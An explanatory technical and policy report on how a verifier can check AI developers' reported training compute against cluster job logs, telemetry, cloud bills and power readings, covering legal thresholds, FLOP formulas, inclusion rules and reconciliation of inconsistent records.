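# Checking AI developers' reported compute use against cluster logs

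## What developers report and what cluster logs record

In compute verification, a person or body called the verifier checks how much computing power an AI developer says it used against evidence of what its machines did. The developer gives a regulator, an auditor or the public a reported total, usually a single figure for the computation used to train one model. The evidence comes mainly from the logs of the computer clusters that did the work, which show which job ran on which chips, when it started and stopped, and who owned it.

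The comparison matters because several laws impose duties on developers whose training compute reaches a threshold. Lawmakers chose this measure partly because developers can estimate it before a model exists and because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Staying below the threshold avoids these duties, which gives developers a reason to keep the figure low.

### Chips, FLOP and GPU-hours

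A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers that have decimal places. "FLOP" is also the plural, used for a number of operations, and FLOP/s means operations per second. AI developers perform these operations on specialised chips, most of them graphics processing units, or GPUs. A GPU-hour is one chip in use for one hour.

Nvidia's H100, for years a standard chip for training, has a theoretical peak close to 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. No training run reaches that peak, because chips have to wait for data to arrive from memory and some calculations cannot start until others finish. The share of the peak that a run achieves is called its utilisation, and it is typically between 20% and 60% for language-model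 training.

A cluster is a large group of such chips joined by a fast network. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 H100s, and xAI's cluster in Memphis reached 100,000 of them in July 2024. At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would take roughly 7 million GPU-hours, or about a month on 10,000 chips.

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference uses a model to produce output, such as an answer to a customer's question. The same chips can do both, and the distinction has become less clear because developers now use inference to write training data for new models. During reinforcement learning, a model also generates attempts at a task and then learns from the results. A record that a chip was busy does not show whether it was being used for training or inference.

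### What the laws ask for

The EU's AI Act contains the most direct duty to report. It presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its training uses more than 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold or of learning that it will. In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) asks for a figure in FLOP to two significant digits and a description of how the provider arrived at it.

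Providers may use any estimation method, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A report of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP is within this margin if the true amount is anywhere from about 1.6 to 3.0 × 10^25. Near the threshold, the margin can determine whether a provider submits a notification at all. A provider might in good faith estimate 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that actually took 1.2 × 10^25, and conclude that it had nothing to notify.

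The notified figure may also be a forecast, because the European Commission expects providers to make an estimate before the main training run begins, when there are no logs to compare it with. A verifier will often do better with the technical documentation that Article 53 and Annex XI of the Act require. The documentation must state the computational resources used for training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. The provider must keep it up to date and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The duty applies to models well below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, since the guidelines use 10^23 FLOP as a rough criterion for a general-purpose model. Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

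California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, both apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's original bill also required a compute cost above $100 million. The final version adopts California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The count includes both integer and floating-point operations, as well as those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications.

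Developers above the compute threshold must report serious safety incidents and publish information about their models. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework and, in New York, register with the state. Neither National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* nor The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* lists a duty to file the compute total. Each developer calculates its own total to determine whether the law covers it. National Law Review advises companies to record this assessment, including their computing assumptions, in a "coverage memorandum", which would be useful for a verifier to request. Illinois's SB 315 also requires independent audits from the start of 2027, but these audits check safety compliance.

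US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told companies to report the existence and location of any cluster with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s). It also required cloud companies to identify foreign customers who used their machines to train highly capable models. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

None of these laws requires anyone to check a reported total against cluster logs, though the EU comes nearest. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand information from providers and to fine them, and Erben and colleagues think its information powers are broad enough to obtain the inputs behind an estimate. They had recommended that every provider calculate its total in two ways, from hardware use and from the model's design, and listed chip utilisation logs covering all of training among the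 core evidence for the hardware method. Under the guidelines, providers instead choose their own method and should document their assumptions. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes an itemised account, modelled on financial reporting, that an auditor can trace line by line, with a justification for every estimate and exemption.

### The total for one run and the split of a company's compute

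The thresholds above all concern the computation behind a single model, but a newer proposal covers how a company divides all its compute. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (November 2026) that frontier AI companies should regularly report how much of their compute goes to AI research and development, to safety research and to serving outside customers, and that third-party auditors should confirm the figures. Lifland wants these disclosures to be a first step toward "pacing", the deliberate slowing of AI development.

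Lifland's main argument is that almost any limit on AI development needs this kind of accounting, including limits that never mention compute. Suppose a company promises to wait some months before using a new model internally. An outsider can confirm the promise only by knowing what all of the company's chips are doing, because the company could run the model on chips that nobody monitors. An auditor would therefore have to establish both that the visible compute follows the claimed split and that no compute is hidden. Lifland has medium confidence in this argument.

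The two disclosures require different evidence. To check the total for one run, a verifier needs only the records of that run, if the developer has identified it honestly. To check a split, the verifier has to account for every GPU-hour and the category it belongs to. A developer could falsify the split without changing the total by labelling research jobs as customer service. The categories can also overlap. Lifland gives the example of a publicly available model that does AI research, the results of which then go back to the company.

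Companies publish little about their compute use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, nine of them about compute. The average score on those nine was 26%. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much compute their final training run used, and only they gave a figure that included research and experiments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Midjourney scored zero on compute. Nine of the 13 named their compute provider, the only compute item that most companies disclosed.

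The models with the highest compute by outside estimates came from the developers that disclosed least about it. AI21 Labs became less open about compute, publishing a training total of 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but none for its 2025 model. The index had a separate indicator for how a company allocates compute internally, and DeepSeek was among the few to earn it. These scores cover only public disclosure, so a company that scored zero may still have given the Commission a figure in confidence.

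### The records a cluster produces

Four kinds of record bear on how much a cluster did.

The most useful record is the scheduler's job log. The scheduler is the program that assigns waiting jobs to free chips, and for each job it logs an identifier, the owner, the number of chips, the start and end times and how the job ended. Chip telemetry is more detailed. Software on each server samples every chip at short intervals and records how busy it was, how much power it drew and how hot it ran. If the developer rents its machines, the cloud company's bill lists the chips and hours it charged for. Power meters on racks and buildings, and the electricity supplier's own meter, record the energy used.

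| Record | What it shows | Who produces it | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job record | Chips, start, end and owner of each job | Whoever operates the cluster, often the developer | Cluster administrators; users choose the job names |
| Chip telemetry | Activity, power draw and temperature of each chip | Monitoring software on the servers | Anyone with administrator rights on the servers or the monitoring database |
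| Cloud bill | Chips and hours charged to a customer | The cloud company | The cloud company |
| Power readings | Energy used by a rack, a building or a site | The site operator; the electricity supplier for the site meter | The operator, except for the supplier's own meter |

Control over the records depends mostly on who owns the machines. A developer that rents from an unrelated cloud company cannot rewrite that company's bills. If the developer owns the data centre, it runs the scheduler and the telemetry and receives no cloud bill, and the electricity supplier may be the only outsider that measured anything. Erben and colleagues write that cloud data is weaker evidence when the developer and the cloud company have close ties or belong to the same firm. Verifiers also tend to receive a database export, which gives whoever prepares it another chance to change the data.

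Three invented job records show what the verifier has to work with.

| Job | Name | Owner | Chips | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48211 | pretrain-main | pretraining | 4,096 | 3 March, 00:00 | 13 March, 00:00 | Failed |
| 48377 | pretrain-main-2 | pretraining | 4,096 | 13 March, 02:00 | 14 March, 08:00 | Completed |
| 48390 | chat-serve | product | 512 | 13 March, 00:00 | 20 March, 00:00 | Completed |

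Job 48211 held 4,096 chips for 240 hours, or 983,040 GPU-hours. Job 48377 used 122,880 GPU-hours and job 48390 used 86,016. The entries contain no FLOP figure, so the verifier must get the chip's speed and utilisation from another source. The entries also don't reliably show what a job was for, because an engineer typed the label "chat-serve" and the scheduler would have accepted any other.

The first two jobs probably belong to one training run. The first crashed, and two hours later the second resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. If that checkpoint was saved six hours before the crash, the second job had to repeat six hours of work, or 24,576 GPU-hours. The job records include those hours like any others, though the work lost in the crash contributed nothing to the finished model. The developer's training log would show when the checkpoint was saved,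 but the job records do not.

In telemetry from common monitoring tools, "GPU utilisation" is the share of time in which a chip was doing any work. A chip can show 100% utilisation while performing 40% of its peak FLOP, and only the lower figure is valid for calculating total compute. Erben and colleagues add that when several programs share a chip, current tools cannot reliably divide the utilisation among them.

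Complete logs are also difficult to work with because hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips, which makes the logs for a long run enormous and full of interruptions. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators instead accept the mean number of chips in use, the mean utilisation and the total running time. This would save developers and regulators a lot of work, but it would also remove the individual entries in which a missing or duplicated job might show up.

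### Honest disagreement, under-reporting and missing runs

The reported total and the logs will rarely agree exactly, even when both sides are careful. Some of the causes are clerical. An accountant who adds the developer's job records to the cloud company's bill counts the same hours twice. If one cluster logs in local time and another in UTC, two jobs can seem to run on the same chips at once. When the clocks go forward in spring, local-time logs overstate a job running on 4,096 chips by 4,096 GPU-hours.

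Mistakes about units or number formats can make a compute total wrong by a factor of two or more. AI servers commonly hold eight GPUs, so reading server-hours as GPU-hours gives a total one-eighth of the true figure. Chips also run about twice as fast each time the number format halves in length, so using the 8-bit peak speed for a run in 16-bit numbers gives a total about double the true figure.

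Other gaps arise because the two sides counted different things, such as failed jobs or discarded experiments. Erben and colleagues would leave out discarded experiments, while Casper and colleagues would count all the compute used to develop the model. Neither choice is dishonest, but a developer can exploit the freedom to choose. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose reported direct development cost was under $6 million. That figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that, by their account, V3 had learned from. A verifier has to settle the counting rule before looking for errors, because the total can be badly misleading even when every number in the report is accurate.

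Erben and colleagues distinguish two forms of deliberate evasion. In the first, the developer declares a model but understates the compute used to produce it. If the logs are intact, they will add up to more than the developer reported, but even a large gap may be innocent. Estimates from hardware use and from model design can differ by a factor of two even when everyone is honest, and Erben and colleagues would treat a mismatch as evidence of non-compliance only when it exceeds a factor of ten. Under that standard, a developer could train a model with 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, report 9.6 × 10^24 and stay below the EU threshold without raising an alarm. The direction of the errors may be more informative than their size. Clerical mistakes should raise the total about as often as they lower it, so a series of errors that all lower it deserves a closer look, although an innocent mistake, such as one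 wrong setting repeated across many jobs, can produce the same pattern.

In the second form, the developer does not declare the run at all. With no reported total to check, the verifier has to start from the hardware and look for chips with unexplained hours of use. The job records may not help, because the developer can delete entries, rename the run or train on machines that the verifier does not know about. The developer can also split the work among several cloud companies, which Erben and colleagues raise as a weakness of relying on cloud data. Each company's records would then be accurate but would show too little use to attract attention.

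## Calculating a total from the logs

Job logs record GPU-hours, but developers usually report FLOP, so a verifier can't compare the two directly. The verifier has to identify the jobs that belong to the model, add up their GPU-hours and convert the total to FLOP. Honest disagreements are mostly about which jobs to include and what utilisation to use in the conversion.

### Which jobs belong in the total

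The EU's AI Act sets its threshold on the "cumulative" computation used for training. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes before its articles, gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of what counts. Pre-training is the long first phase, in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. Synthetic data is training material produced by a model, and fine-tuning is later training on smaller, chosen data.

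For everything else, the verifier needs a rule for what to include. Casper and colleagues would count all of a project's compute, because a developer could move work into any exempt category. Erben and colleagues, in Annex 1 of their study, start with the operations that update the final model's parameters. They include a borderline technique if it updates those parameters directly or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. The European Commission takes an intermediate approach, counting all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with listed exceptions.

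| Work | Casper and colleagues | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps lost in a crash | Count | Leave out | Leave out |
| Discarded experiments | Count | Leave out | Leave out if people only learned lessons from them |
| Generating synthetic data | Count | Leave out if other models could use the data | Count, including discarded samples, unless the data is public |
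| Rollouts: attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning | Count | Count | Count |
| Training a teacher model, whose outputs another model learns from (distillation) | Count | Leave out | Leave out |
| Training a reward model, which scores another model's answers | Count | Usually leave out | Leave out |
| Recomputation: repeating calculations to save memory | Count | Absent from their parameter formula | Leave out |
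| Safety testing | Leave out if it only reduces risk | Leave out | Leave out |

None of the three mentions crashed jobs, so the first row is based on their general rules. The Commission doesn't mention rollouts either, but they fit its rule for synthetic data that nobody outside the company can obtain.

For a crash, the choice of rule usually makes little difference. The invented pre-training run in the job table above used 1,105,920 GPU-hours, and the crash wasted 24,576 of them, or 2.2%.

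Rollouts can make up nearly all of the compute. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while learning from that move took about 10^11. Counting only the learning would leave out more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues include the search because the positions it produced were useful mainly to the version of the program that had just played them.

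Other techniques add very little to the total. The same study gives the example of Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI. Teaching it to prefer some answers over others took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/80,000 of the 4 × 10^25 FLOP used for its original training. With cases like this in mind, Erben and colleagues would let a developer skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about one of them. This saves a lot of paperwork for a run far from any threshold, but if a run is just above one, leaving out nearly 20% of its compute is enough to bring the reported figure below it.

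If a developer generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the compute for all 100, since the developer needed them all to find the ten. It counts none of that compute if the data is publicly accessible, or if the experiment fails and the developer throws the data away. Whether a generation job belongs in the total can therefore depend on events weeks after it finished, which the scheduler's entry for the job will not show.

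Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, so that the accounting doesn't favour a company that buys such data over one that makes the same data in-house. They admit that this is hard to reconcile with the recital, which explicitly lists synthetic data generation. Casper and colleagues worry more about evasion. They exempt resources that a developer gets free from others, but suggest that regulators still count anything the developer itself released in, for example, the six months before the project began. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model, download it again and start its count from zero.

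For a distilled model, it is harder to decide whether the total should include the compute used to train its teacher. Leaving that compute out allows misleadingly small figures, such as DeepSeek-V3's reported cost. But if one teacher has ten students, including its training in each student's total counts the same GPU-hours ten times. The developer's reported totals would then add up to more compute than its clusters could have supplied. The developer could avoid this by itemising its account, listing the teacher's training once and naming the teacher in each student's entry.

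### The log that such a rule needs

Ordinary job records don't contain enough information to apply any of these rules. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a fuller log as the basis for the allocation disclosures that Lifland recommends. Every entry would give the GPU-hours, chip type and time window. The other fields would depend on the kind of work.

| Workload | Who ran it | What it worked on | Links to other work |
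|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner | Code and datasets | Jobs and AI agents it started; the agent that started it |
| Inference for customers | Customer's access key or login | Model, tokens, transcript | Whether the output feeds into training |
| Inference inside the company | Access key | Model, tokens, transcript | Whether the output feeds into training; research jobs it launched |
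| Monitoring for misuse | Owner | Model, tokens, transcript | The workloads it monitors |

Tokens are the words and parts of words that a language model reads and writes. The log would omit transcripts where the company has promised a customer not to keep any data.

The links are the most useful addition. AI agents at these companies now start training jobs and other agents, so the owner's name on a job may reveal little about who wanted it done or why. With the links, a verifier could trace a job back through the agents to the work that prompted it. The field for output that feeds into training is also useful, because some customer traffic later becomes training data, and Dean and Larsen would show that traffic separately in the disclosure.

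The log is designed to show how a company divides its compute, and it works less well for calculating the total used to train one model. Research entries have no field for the model, so a verifier would have to use the code and datasets to work out which jobs trained a given model. Rollouts are logged as inference inside the company, and the log would show that their output feeds into training but not which model it trains. To find that out, the verifier would need to follow the links from each training job to the inference it started. The log also lacks the number format and utilisation, which are needed to convert GPU-hours into FLOP. Adding the trained model and the number format to each research entry would take little effort and make the log far more useful for checking compute thresholds.

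Dean and Larsen also ask companies to estimate idle compute, which can't be calculated from a list of jobs. It includes spare machines, downtime and racks not yet in service.

### Adding up different chips

A new chip can do much more work in an hour than an old one. Dean and Larsen suggest converting all GPU-hours to one unit, such as the "H100-equivalent", and having each company publish its conversion ratios. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses a method from the research group Epoch AI, which divides a chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers by the H100's.

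The same conversion works with 16-bit speeds. The Commission uses 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s for the A100, the H100's predecessor, and the H100's figure is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s. One A100-hour therefore equals about 0.303 H100-hours, and 200,000 A100-hours equal about 61,000 H100-hours.

Peak speed is a poor measure of inference performance, which also depends on a chip's memory and its links to other chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore compares chips on those features as well. The two measures diverged within a year, as capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold and 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*).

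When a company discloses how it allocates compute, the ratio it uses to convert between chip types can change the result. Suppose a company does research on 10,000 H100s and serves customers from 10,000 newer chips. Research accounts for 33% of its compute if each newer chip counts as two H100s, but only 22% if each counts as 3.5. Publishing the ratios at least lets outsiders redo the calculation.

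A verifier who wants the total for one model can avoid the problem by calculating FLOP separately for each type of chip and then adding the results. The Commission also allows a weighted average of the peak speeds, with the number of chips of each type as the weights. This average is reliable only if all the chips run for the same time and at the same utilisation. If 1,000 H100s run for 100 hours and 1,000 A100s run for 300 hours, multiplying all 400,000 GPU-hours by the average peak speed overstates the total FLOP by 36%. The Commission's instructions prevent this mistake if the provider follows them fully, because they require a separate calculation for each period in which the number of chips stays constant.

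### Two formulas for the total

The hardware formula starts from the logs:

**training FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilisation**

The factor of 3,600 converts hours to seconds. The Commission illustrates the formula with an unnamed image generator that took 200,000 hours on A100s. With a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total is about 10^23 FLOP.

The second formula ignores the hardware and uses the design of the model:

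**training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

The six operations per parameter per token come from the two passes of a training step. In the forward pass, the model processes a token and makes a prediction, using each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass calculates how to adjust the parameters, which takes about twice as many operations, or four. If the developer freezes some parameters so that they no longer change, each of those requires about four operations per token instead of six.

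The calculation counts only the parameters used to process each token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through a small part of the network. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token, so entering the full number would make the total about 18 times too high.

The formula also leaves out most of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in a text. This computation grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues compared the simple formula with a detailed count for Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% more. In its benchmark of the same model, NVIDIA uses a figure of 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for a text of 8,192 tokens, which is 9% more than the simple formula gives. The simple formula would fall further short for models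 trained mainly on very long documents.

### Where the utilisation figure comes from

The verifier usually gets the utilisation from the developer. The standard calculation, shown in NVIDIA's benchmark, divides the number of operations the model needs for one training step by the product of the time the step took, the number of chips and the peak speed of each chip.

This is a problem when using one formula to check the other. The developer works out "the operations that the model needs" from the model's design and the number of tokens, which are also the inputs to the second formula. Multiplying the resulting utilisation by the chips, hours and peak speed cancels out those three and gives the second formula's answer again. The two estimates will therefore match even if the developer has understated the number of tokens.

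A verifier can still use the GPU-hours from the logs and the FLOP calculated from the model's design to work out the implied utilisation, then check whether it is plausible. A stronger check needs an operation count from another source. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests rerunning parts of the program under a software profiler or with the chips' built-in counters.

The total also depends on whether it includes recomputation. To save memory, developers often discard some of the forward pass's intermediate results and calculate them again when the backward pass needs them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a developer that declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The declared figure is correct under the Commission's rule but a third too low under Casper and colleagues'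 rule.

The verifier has to know which kind of utilisation the developer has supplied. Model FLOP utilisation counts only the operations the model needs, while hardware FLOP utilisation counts every operation the chip performs, including repeated ones. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a run with a model utilisation of 40% would have a hardware utilisation of 60%, and using the 60% under the Commission's rule would inflate the total by half. That example is at the high end, since repeating the whole forward pass once adds two operations to the usual six per parameter per token, an increase of a third.

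Scher and Thiergart point out that a developer could also hide undeclared work in the gap by calling it recomputation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes limiting the ratio of hardware utilisation to model utilisation. The strictest limit would forbid all recomputation and make training substantially less efficient.

### Trying the formulas on published models

Llama 3.1 405B is a good test because Meta published the inputs for both formulas. *Llama 3.1* reports that Meta trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens, using 2,048 servers and the 16-bit number format bfloat16. Meta's model card gives 30.84 million H100-hours. DeepSeek's report on DeepSeek-V3 gives 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million H800-hours of pre-training. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips but the same peak speed for bfloat16 arithmetic.

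| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in use | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP |
| GPU-hours | 30.84 million | 2.664 million |
| Implied utilisation, 16-bit peak | 35% | 35% |
| Implied utilisation, 8-bit peak | Not applicable | 17% |

Llama's implied utilisation of 35% is a little below the roughly 40% that Meta reported for the main part of the run. Using 40% in the hardware formula gives 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, 16% more than the simple formula gives. Attention explains nearly half of the gap, since Erben and colleagues' detailed count, which includes it, raises the implied utilisation to 37%. The rest could be time lost to failures, or phases in which the chips ran less efficiently.

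A verifier could easily put the wrong hours into this calculation. The model card also gives 39.3 million GPU-hours for all three sizes of Llama 3.1, and using that figure would overstate the largest model's hours by 27%. Some accounts say that the largest model's run lasted about 54 days, which on 16,384 chips would be 21 million GPU-hours. That is almost a third less than Meta's figure for that model, and it implies a utilisation of 50%, which is within the usual range. A plausibility check on utilisation could therefore easily miss a developer leaving a third of a run's hours out of its logs.

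DeepSeek-V3 shows why the number format matters. An H100's peak is 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of the heavy multiplication in 8-bit and some other work in 16-bit, so neither peak is exactly right. The run looks as efficient as Llama's when measured against the 16-bit peak, and half as efficient when measured against the 8-bit peak. Either peak can be used, as long as the utilisation is measured against the same one. A verifier who combined the 8-bit peak with 35%, a typical utilisation against the 16-bit peak, would get 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the figure calculated from the model's design.

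Under the AI Act, the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. When a chip uses more than one number format, Erben and colleagues would use the peak speed of the smallest format and accept that the total may be too high. This protects a regulator against under-reporting, but a developer near a threshold would have good reason to object.

Outsiders can seldom repeat this calculation. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform in May 2026 and found that developers rarely described the hardware they had trained on. A verifier will usually have to request the inputs in confidence.

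### How large the error is

The hardware formula multiplies its inputs, so a 10% error in any of them makes the total 10% wrong. With complete job records, the number of chips and the hours should be accurate to within a few per cent. The peak speed can be read from the chip's data sheet once the number format is known. Utilisation is therefore usually the largest source of error. If the hours are uncertain by 2% and the utilisation by 15%, and the two errors are unrelated, the combined uncertainty is still about 15%, so better logs would barely reduce it.

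The Commission's 30% margin is wide enough for a measured utilisation but too narrow for a guess. A reported utilisation of 40% would be acceptable if the true figure were between 28% and 52%, provided the other inputs were right. A verifier who knows only that utilisation usually falls between 20% and 60%, and so assumes 40%, could be off by half that figure in either direction.

Most of the error in the second formula comes from the number of tokens. Developers often train on the same text several times, and the token count must include each repetition. They also train in phases, with different data and sometimes with part of the model frozen, so an estimate that covers only pre-training leaves out the later phases. Reinforcement learning adds to the error because generating a rollout takes a forward pass for each token, and the developer may never train the model on many of the rollouts.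 The hardware formula includes all of this computation automatically, as long as it ran on machines whose logs the verifier has.

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models from Epoch AI's database. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Given that spread, the two estimates probably differ by more than a factor of two for a few models whose developers report honestly. The tenfold difference that Erben and colleagues set as the standard for non-compliance is far larger than these figures suggest for honest reports, so a regulator could start asking questions at a factor of three or four without troubling many honest developers.

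Erben and colleagues would average the two estimates to get a single total. If the true figure is the geometric mean (the square root of the two estimates multiplied together), an average disagreement by a factor of 1.4 means each method is off by a factor of 1.18, which is within the Commission's margin. They use the geometric mean in the main text but the harmonic mean in Annex 1. The harmonic mean is always lower when the estimates differ. For estimates of 7.2 × 10^24 and 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25, above the EU threshold, and the harmonic mean is 9.6 × 10^24, below it.

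### A developer with three clusters

An invented example makes it possible to compare the checks in an audit on the same numbers. A developer trained one model on three clusters, A, B and C. All of the chips were H100s, and all of the work used 16-bit numbers at a utilisation of 40%. One H100-hour then comes to:

**3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 = 1.424 × 10^18 FLOP**

The developer reports 63 million GPU-hours for the model. Each cluster has its own logs, and the verifier adds up the GPU-hours recorded in them for that model.

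| | GPU-hours | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster A | 24 million | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| Cluster B | 22 million | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| Cluster C | 26 million | 3.7 × 10^25 |
| Sum of the cluster totals | 72 million | 1.03 × 10^26 |
| Reported total | 63 million | 9.0 × 10^25 |

The developer and the verifier have agreed on the inclusion rule, so one side leaving out experiments or synthetic data does not explain the missing 9 million GPU-hours. At least one of the four figures must be wrong. Which figures are wrong matters legally, because the reported total is below the 10^26 threshold in California and New York and the sum of the cluster totals is above it.

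The Commission's 30% margin would not resolve the discrepancy, because for a report of 63 million GPU-hours it covers anything from 44 to 82 million, including the 72 million in the clusters' logs. The second formula would not help much either. If the estimate based on the model's design were 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP, the logged 72 million hours would imply a utilisation of 35%, the same as Llama's, and the developer could say that its chips had run less efficiently than it first thought.

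The total in FLOP is also very sensitive to the utilisation. The clusters' 72 million GPU-hours are below the threshold of 10^26 FLOP if the true utilisation is under 39%, and the reported 63 million are above it at 45%. The gap between the two counts is 9 million GPU-hours whatever the utilisation was, so it makes sense to find the errors in the hours before converting to FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the threshold corresponds to 70.2 million GPU-hours, so removing 1.8 million hours from the clusters' accounts would bring the model under it.

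## Finding the smallest corrections that make the records agree

The accounts of clusters A, B and C add up to 72 million GPU-hours, but the developer reported 63 million. Before asking anyone for an explanation, a verifier can work out which corrections would make the figures agree and how large each would need to be. Database researchers call such a correction a repair. The idea goes back to *Consistent query answers in inconsistent databases* (Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki, 1999), which used it to define what one can still learn from a database that contradicts itself.

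An integrity constraint is a rule that correct records must satisfy, such as "each job has one record". A database is inconsistent if it breaks any of its constraints. A repair is a changed version of the database that satisfies all the constraints and differs from the original as little as possible. Suppose a log contains two records for the same job, one listing 4,096 chips and the other 2,048. Deleting either record makes the log consistent, so there are two repairs, and nothing in the log shows which one is right. Arenas and colleagues therefore relied only on answers that are the same in every repair.

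### Rules for compute records

Four rules cover most of what a verifier can check inside the records themselves.

| Rule | In symbols | A mistake that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The reported total equals the sum of the cluster totals | T = A + B + C | The developer counts a cloud bill and the job records for the same hours |
| Each cluster total equals the sum of its job records | A = sum of (chips × hours) over the jobs on A | An export leaves out a job or repeats one |
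| No chip runs two exclusive jobs at once | Exclusive use of a chip in any hour ≤ 1 GPU-hour | Two logs use different time zones |
| Use does not exceed capacity | GPU-hours used ≤ chips × hours in the period | A script adds the same month twice |

The first two rules concern the hours spent on one model, so they hold only after the developer and the verifier have agreed on which jobs to include. The other two apply to everything a cluster ran, except that the third must be limited to exclusive jobs, which don't share their chips with other jobs.

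Job 48377 in the earlier table of job records shows how the third rule catches a clock error. The job started at 02:00 UTC on 13 March, two hours after job 48211 crashed. If the log had recorded its start time in a time zone three hours behind UTC, it would seem to have started at 23:00 on 12 March, and 4,096 chips would seem to have run both jobs for an hour.

The capacity rule is the simplest of the four. A cluster of 10,000 chips can supply at most 7.2 million GPU-hours in a 30-day month, so any higher figure is wrong whatever the other records show.

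In practice, the equalities need a tolerance. A developer that rounds its total to the nearest million GPU-hours would break the first rule almost every time, so the verifier might allow a difference of up to half a million. The gap of 9 million in the example is far too large to come from rounding.

### Deleting rows and changing numbers

In the original theory, a repair deletes or inserts whole rows, which works well for duplicate records. If an export lists job 48390 twice, deleting one copy removes 86,016 GPU-hours that the cluster never supplied and leaves every other record unchanged.

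Deleting rows works badly when a row is real but contains a wrong number. Deleting job 48377 would remove its apparent overlap with job 48211, which comes from a clock error, but would also remove 122,880 GPU-hours of real work. Shifting its start and end times by three hours fixes the overlap without changing the GPU-hours.

*Consistent query answers on numerical databases under aggregate constraints* (Flesca, Furfaro and Parisi, 2005) makes the same argument about scanned accounts. Software that reads a printed table often mistakes one digit for another, but it rarely omits or adds a row. The paper therefore lets a repair change only the numbers that record a measurement, such as a price or a weight, and keeps the rows and labels fixed.

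A scheduler's database can lose rows when a server fails, and an export can cut off the last week of a month. The verifier could repair the log by inserting a row, but they would know only how many GPU-hours were missing and would have to invent the job's name, owner and dates. It is safer to add a single line for "unexplained hours" to the cluster's accounts and ask the developer what belongs there.

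### Changing as few figures as possible

Flesca and colleagues studied aggregate constraints. Each constraint sums chosen groups of records, multiplies each sum by a constant and requires the combined result to be no greater than some limit. An equality can be written as two such inequalities, so T = A + B + C, where A, B and C are the cluster totals, becomes T − (A + B + C) ≤ 0 and (A + B + C) − T ≤ 0. The rules in the table fit this form directly, except the overlap rule, which first needs the log cut into fixed time slots.

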